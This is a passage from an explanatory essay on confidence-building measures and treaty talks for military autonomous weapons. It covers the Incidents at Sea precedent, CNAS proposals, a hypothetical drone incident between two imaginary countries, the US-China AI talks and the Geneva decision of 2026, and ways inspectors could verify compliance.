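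The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. Soviet and American crews had harassed each other for years with close passes and mock attacks. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required each navy to give notice of activities that might endanger shipping. The two navies also met regularly to review complaints. Neither had to give up any ships, and each could see whether the other was keeping the rules.

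CNAS credits the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union with a "perceived success" in reducing the risk of escalation. Relations between the two countries were already improving when they signed it, so it is hard to know how much the agreement added. It also didn't end harassment at sea. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

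The agreement also has a gap for drones. CNAS (2024) points out that a Russian fighter's harassment of an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken the agreement if the drone had had a crew.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

In 2021 CNAS proposed filling this gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for air and sea. States would agree on how their autonomous systems should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a way for their armed forces to ask each other questions, perhaps including a hotline. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding, but states would probably have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

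CNAS compares this with prize law, which governed captures at sea for centuries. A warship or privateer might be out of contact with its government for long periods, so states settled in advance which ships it could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat captured crews. An autonomous drone is similarly out of contact when its radio link is jammed.

The best rules are ones that nobody gains by breaking. CNAS gives the example of a state that announces that its drones will never fire first but will always fire back. If every state did this, no drone would start a fight and nobody would have much reason to shoot at one. But a drone following this rule might mistake a warning shot for an attack and return fire. States would therefore have to define what counts as being fired on, and the drones' software would have to be able to detect it.

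Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that now is a good time for an agreement of this kind, because AI is already useful to armed forces but they have not yet settled what their future systems will look like. The agreement may be able to draw partly on the model regulations for uncrewed aircraft that the International Civil Aviation Organization has been developing.

### After an unexplained shot

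CNAS leaves the details open. To illustrate what they might involve, suppose two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, have signed an agreement, and a Southland drone fires on a Northland patrol ship.

A week earlier, Southland had told Northland's navy that autonomous drones would patrol that stretch of sea, and had given the dates and the drones' markings. When the shot comes, the ship's captain reports it to Northland's naval headquarters, where a duty officer calls the duty officer in Southland. Northland gives the time, the place, the drone's markings and the damage. Southland confirms that the drone is its own, says whether anyone ordered the shot, and pulls its other drones back. Southland may have to say that it doesn't know yet whether the shot was ordered, but pulling the drones back still helps because Northland can watch it happen on radar.

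Over the next few days, Southland hands over the drone's flight path, the limits its commander had set, the time of its last contact with an operator and what its sensors recorded. It does not have to reveal the drone's code. Northland hands over the ship's radar and radio records, which would show whether the ship had been jamming the drone. Officers from both navies then meet to agree on what happened, and Southland might pay for the damage.

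Southland has several reasons to lie or refuse to answer. If its government ordered the shot, it will want to blame the software. If the software did fail, admitting it would tell Northland that the rest of the fleet may have the same fault. Northland might also hide that its ship provoked the drone. Either side might also not answer the phone. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

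An explanation is more believable if it comes with an action that a liar would want to avoid. If Southland fired to drive Northland's ships away, grounding its drones and leaving the area would give up what it had gained. Southland could still wait a month and try again, but the agreement would leave a shared record of every claimed malfunction. That record would make it harder to hide a series of deliberate attacks among real faults, the danger identified in the calculation for the drone incident.

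### Markings, notices and borders

CNAS also suggests marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, so that others know they are autonomous. It cautions that states would need strong reasons to mark their systems truthfully, and that many systems can switch between modes. Even operators have sometimes misunderstood what mode their own system was in, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, and a foreign captain would find it even harder to tell. A marking might also invite attack if commanders think that shooting at a machine carries little risk.

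An agreed signal that a drone is out of control looks useful. In a report for CNAS (2024), Tom Shugart recommends such a signal, along with keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed systems. Ships that can't manoeuvre already show two black balls by day or two red lights at night so that others keep clear. A state could fake the drone signal to get close to a target, but probably only once, because nobody would believe it the next time.

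In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. With a similar notice, another state could tell Northland that the 500 drones taking off on Tuesday are training, but the notice wouldn't prove it. Russia said its forces in Belarus were taking part in an exercise shortly before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

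States could also keep autonomous weapons away from borders and disputed waters. CNAS admits that the most dangerous places are those where states dispute ownership, and that a government may fear that keeping its drones out will weaken its claim. CNAS expects this measure to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some arrangement for avoiding clashes.

Limits of this kind may make a clash less deadly even when they don't prevent it. India and China had agreements covering military behaviour on their border, but their troops still fought a deadly clash there in 2020. They mostly fought without firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down.

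### What governments have agreed so far

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise to test military AI, train people to resist automation bias, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. The declaration isn't legally binding. Almost sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. China proposed a broader AI initiative in October 2023, which Lawfare describes as a response to the declaration. The first version of the declaration also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that commitment from the revised text later in 2023.

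The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, have lost support among the great powers. The United States and China both backed the "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States backed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

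The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 it passed a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In 2025 more than 150 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

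President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS had suggested a similar promise for discussion in January 2021. It argued that cheating would do the other side little harm, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep people in charge. For the same reason, the Lima statement probably changed little. States that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may want an automated "dead hand" to do it for them. Such a promise would restrain these states most, and they have the most reason not to sign.

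CNAS also proposed requiring a crew on any nuclear-armed vehicle that is meant to return, such as a bomber or submarine. The rule might not cover Russia's Poseidon, because it isn't meant to return.

### American and Chinese contacts in 2026

Before Trump's visit to China in 2026, the United States and China had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. During the visit they agreed to start talking again, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

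After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. The American one refers to "SI incidents" because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship, officers could use either the AI channel or the military one, so they would need to have agreed beforehand which to use.

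Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic modes of missile defences and the autonomous weapons that Pentagon policy allows after a senior review. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding about major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee safety, since a crew was involved in shooting down the British Tornado in 2003.

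Experts disagree about how ambitious these talks should be. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical advice on matters such as cybersecurity and unreliable AI. The talks would not cover export controls or seek an arms control deal. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts, which MacCarthy and Schonander think would avoid a repeat of the stalled 2024 meeting.

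Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, would go further. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss told an audience in Beijing that a global convention was unrealistic for now. Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing dangerous technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and hoped the United States and China would take it up. A moratorium would do more than an exchange of advice, but each government would need a way to know that the other had not secretly crossed a threshold.

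### The Geneva decision

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the agreed text uses "elaborate" instead. The parties will decide later whether the instrument should be binding.

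Most governments wanted more than this. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide figure as 130, which must include some countries outside the convention.

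Supporters argue that the laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, for example, but set no limit on how long a weapon may search for a target by itself. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or control. The ICRC (2026) argued for human control at the UN Security Council three days after the Geneva decision.

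The United States, Russia and Israel reply that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Washington proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened during the year, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), which lists India and Turkey among the states that also preferred guidelines. *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a Russian official also called a ban premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" means.

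The American argument is hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which sets more detailed rules for the Pentagon's own forces than the laws of war do. The Pentagon may still prefer rules it can change or waive without asking other governments.

The result is closest to the proposal by Britain, France and Germany to start work and leave the legal status open. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a deadline and a text to produce, but any one of the 128 parties can still stop that text from becoming binding.

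### What inspectors could check

Cold War treaties mostly limited things that were large and hard to hide. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, and an inspector who had counted the warheads on a missile knew that nobody could add more in a few minutes. Software can be changed that quickly. An update could allow a drone that needs a person's approval for every shot to fire without approval. The update would leave no mark on the outside of the drone, and it could reach a thousand others at the same time.

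Inspecting the code itself could show Northland how to fool the drones, and its inspectors still couldn't be sure that the copy they saw was the one in use.

CNAS proposes rules about how drones behave, because other states can see what a drone does even if they can't see its code. Northland's radar can show whether a drone entered a forbidden zone or came too close to a ship, and its crews know who fired first. Such rules work best in peacetime and early in a crisis, because a drone that follows them for years could still have a wartime mode that nobody outside Southland has seen.

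A weapon's hardware can also help show whether a person can control it. Anyone who examined the wreckage of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, for example, could see that they had no antennas. A treaty could require a working radio link, and inspectors could check for one, at least on captured or displayed weapons. But an antenna only shows that a person could intervene, and an enemy can jam the link. The crew rule for nuclear bombers would be easier to check, because a cockpit is hard to fake.

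States could also make records harder to alter after an incident. Before a patrol, Southland could run its drone's software through a standard mathematical function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and give the hash to Northland. The hash reveals almost nothing about the software, but changing even one character of the software would produce a different hash. If the drone later fired on a ship, a neutral expert could examine the software and confirm that it matched the hash, so Southland could not invent an innocent version after the event. Southland could still have put different software on the drone, unless Northland recovered the drone's computer and checked that too.

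States could also publish how they test military AI without revealing what a particular weapon can do. CNAS sees a drawback, because a rival that learns to test better may build better weapons. A government might still prefer that to facing a rival with unreliable weapons if it fears starting a war by accident more than losing one.

### Too weak or too early?

Critics of voluntary measures can point to a poor record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. War on the Rocks reports that scenario exercises suggest confidence-building measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when states need them most. Prize law also failed in the First World War. It required submarines to surface and warn merchant ships, but doing so put them at risk of being sunk, and the result was unrestricted submarine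 warfare.

This record is a good reason not to rely on such measures in wartime. It is a weaker reason not to have them, because they are meant for the period before a war, when both sides still want to avoid one. A country can also adopt some of them without the other side's consent. Northland can announce how its drones will behave and then keep to it, and Shugart recommends that the United States do something similar if it can't reach an agreement with China.

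Opponents of a treaty argue that nobody could verify compliance and it would be out of date by the time it took effect. CNAS notes that a century ago governments correctly foresaw the danger of air attack and poison gas, but often wrote rules that didn't suit the weapons as they developed. UNIDIR (2023) considers a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic, although the states in Geneva are discussing a much narrower set of weapons.

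Some weapons bans work without verification and others don't. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used them widely. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme after signing it. Blinding lasers were never very useful to armies, whereas autonomous weapons already are. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people might hold if armed forces can do without them, but a ban on autonomy in general would give almost everyone a reason to cheat.

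A treaty on weapons also wouldn't solve most of the problems in the table. It might protect civilians, but it would probably not cover a drone that jams the wrong radar or an analyst who trusts a false report. Rules for encounters could help with the drone, and governments could adopt them without first agreeing on what AI is. For example, a rule that uncrewed aircraft must stay 500 metres away from warships applies whether a remote pilot or a program is flying.
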